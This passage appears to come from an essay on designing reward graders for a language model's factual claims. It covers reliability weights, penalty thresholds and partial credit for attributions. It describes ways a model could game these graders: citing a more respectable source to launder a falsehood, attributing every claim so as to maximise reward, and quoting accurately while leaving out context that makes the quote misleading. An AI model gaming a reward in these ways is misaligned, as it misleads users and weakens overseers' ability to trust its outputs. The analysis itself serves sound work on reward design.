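The natural fix is to give more credit for better sources. *FARCA* (2026) averages "reliability-weighted" scores for how well evidence supports each fact in a model's reasoning. A developer could use a similar formula, weighting each score by the reliability of the source. This scoring would follow local reductionism, because the credit would depend on the speaker's record on the subject.

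Using the source's reliability as *q* in the penalty formula works better than multiplying support by reliability. With multiplication, a claim from a source that is right 65% of the time would score 0.65, and since that is more than zero, the model would always gain by stating it. With the penalty formula at t = 0.75, the claim scores 0.65 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.40, so the model should leave it out unless it has other support.

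A model could game either version by citing a more respectable source for the same claim. When *Cureus* repeated the bixonimania claim, a model could have cited the journal instead of the preprint and earned a higher reward for the same falsehood. To prevent this, the grader would have to trace the journal's claim back to the preprint. Weights based on past reliability can also undervalue good new evidence. In 1956 they might have favoured the textbooks' chromosome count over Tjio and Levan's new one.

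### Attributing everything

A grader who marked an attributed claim as if the model had asserted it as its own would penalize models for accurately reporting what people have written. An attributed claim is sometimes the whole answer, as when someone asks what a guideline recommends.

But if a true attribution always earns a full point, a model scores best by attributing every claim. At t = 0.75, a flat statement based on one of the sources that are right 95% of the time earns an average of 0.80 points, while "this source reports that..." earns 1.00 as long as the model quotes correctly. For the weaker sources, attribution raises the average from −0.40 to 1.00. The model would then attribute even the capital of Australia to an atlas and leave users to work out what to believe. A strict reductionist would allow a text-only model only to attribute claims in this way. Pham and colleagues tested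 copying, short answers and refusals, but not attributing every claim.

A developer could give attributions a smaller reward. If a true attribution earns *b* points, a flat statement is the better choice only when

q − L × (1 − q) > b, or q > (L + b) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 and *b* = 0.2, the model should state a claim flatly when it is more than 80% sure, and attribute it otherwise. With *b* = 1 the threshold is 100%, so the model should attribute everything. With *b* = 0 an attribution earns no more than "I don't know", although it usually tells the user more. A small positive *b* therefore seems sensible, but at *b* = 0.2 the model could earn 0.2 points by quoting any page, including one it has good reason to think is false.

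The grader could check whether the source makes the claim and, separately, score the model's stated confidence that the claim is true, as RLCR does. This would reduce the temptation to use a bad source as an excuse for a false claim. Quoting the source accurately could still earn the small reward, but the model would get a poor confidence score if it were confident in a false claim. Scoring confidence requires an answer key for the underlying claim, so this approach suits training questions better than everyday use.

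The grader should also read enough of the source to see what the model left out. "A preprint gives a figure of one in 90,000" is accurate, but it would mislead most users if the model had the full text. "A preprint gives that figure, but it also describes its 50 participants as made up" should score higher.
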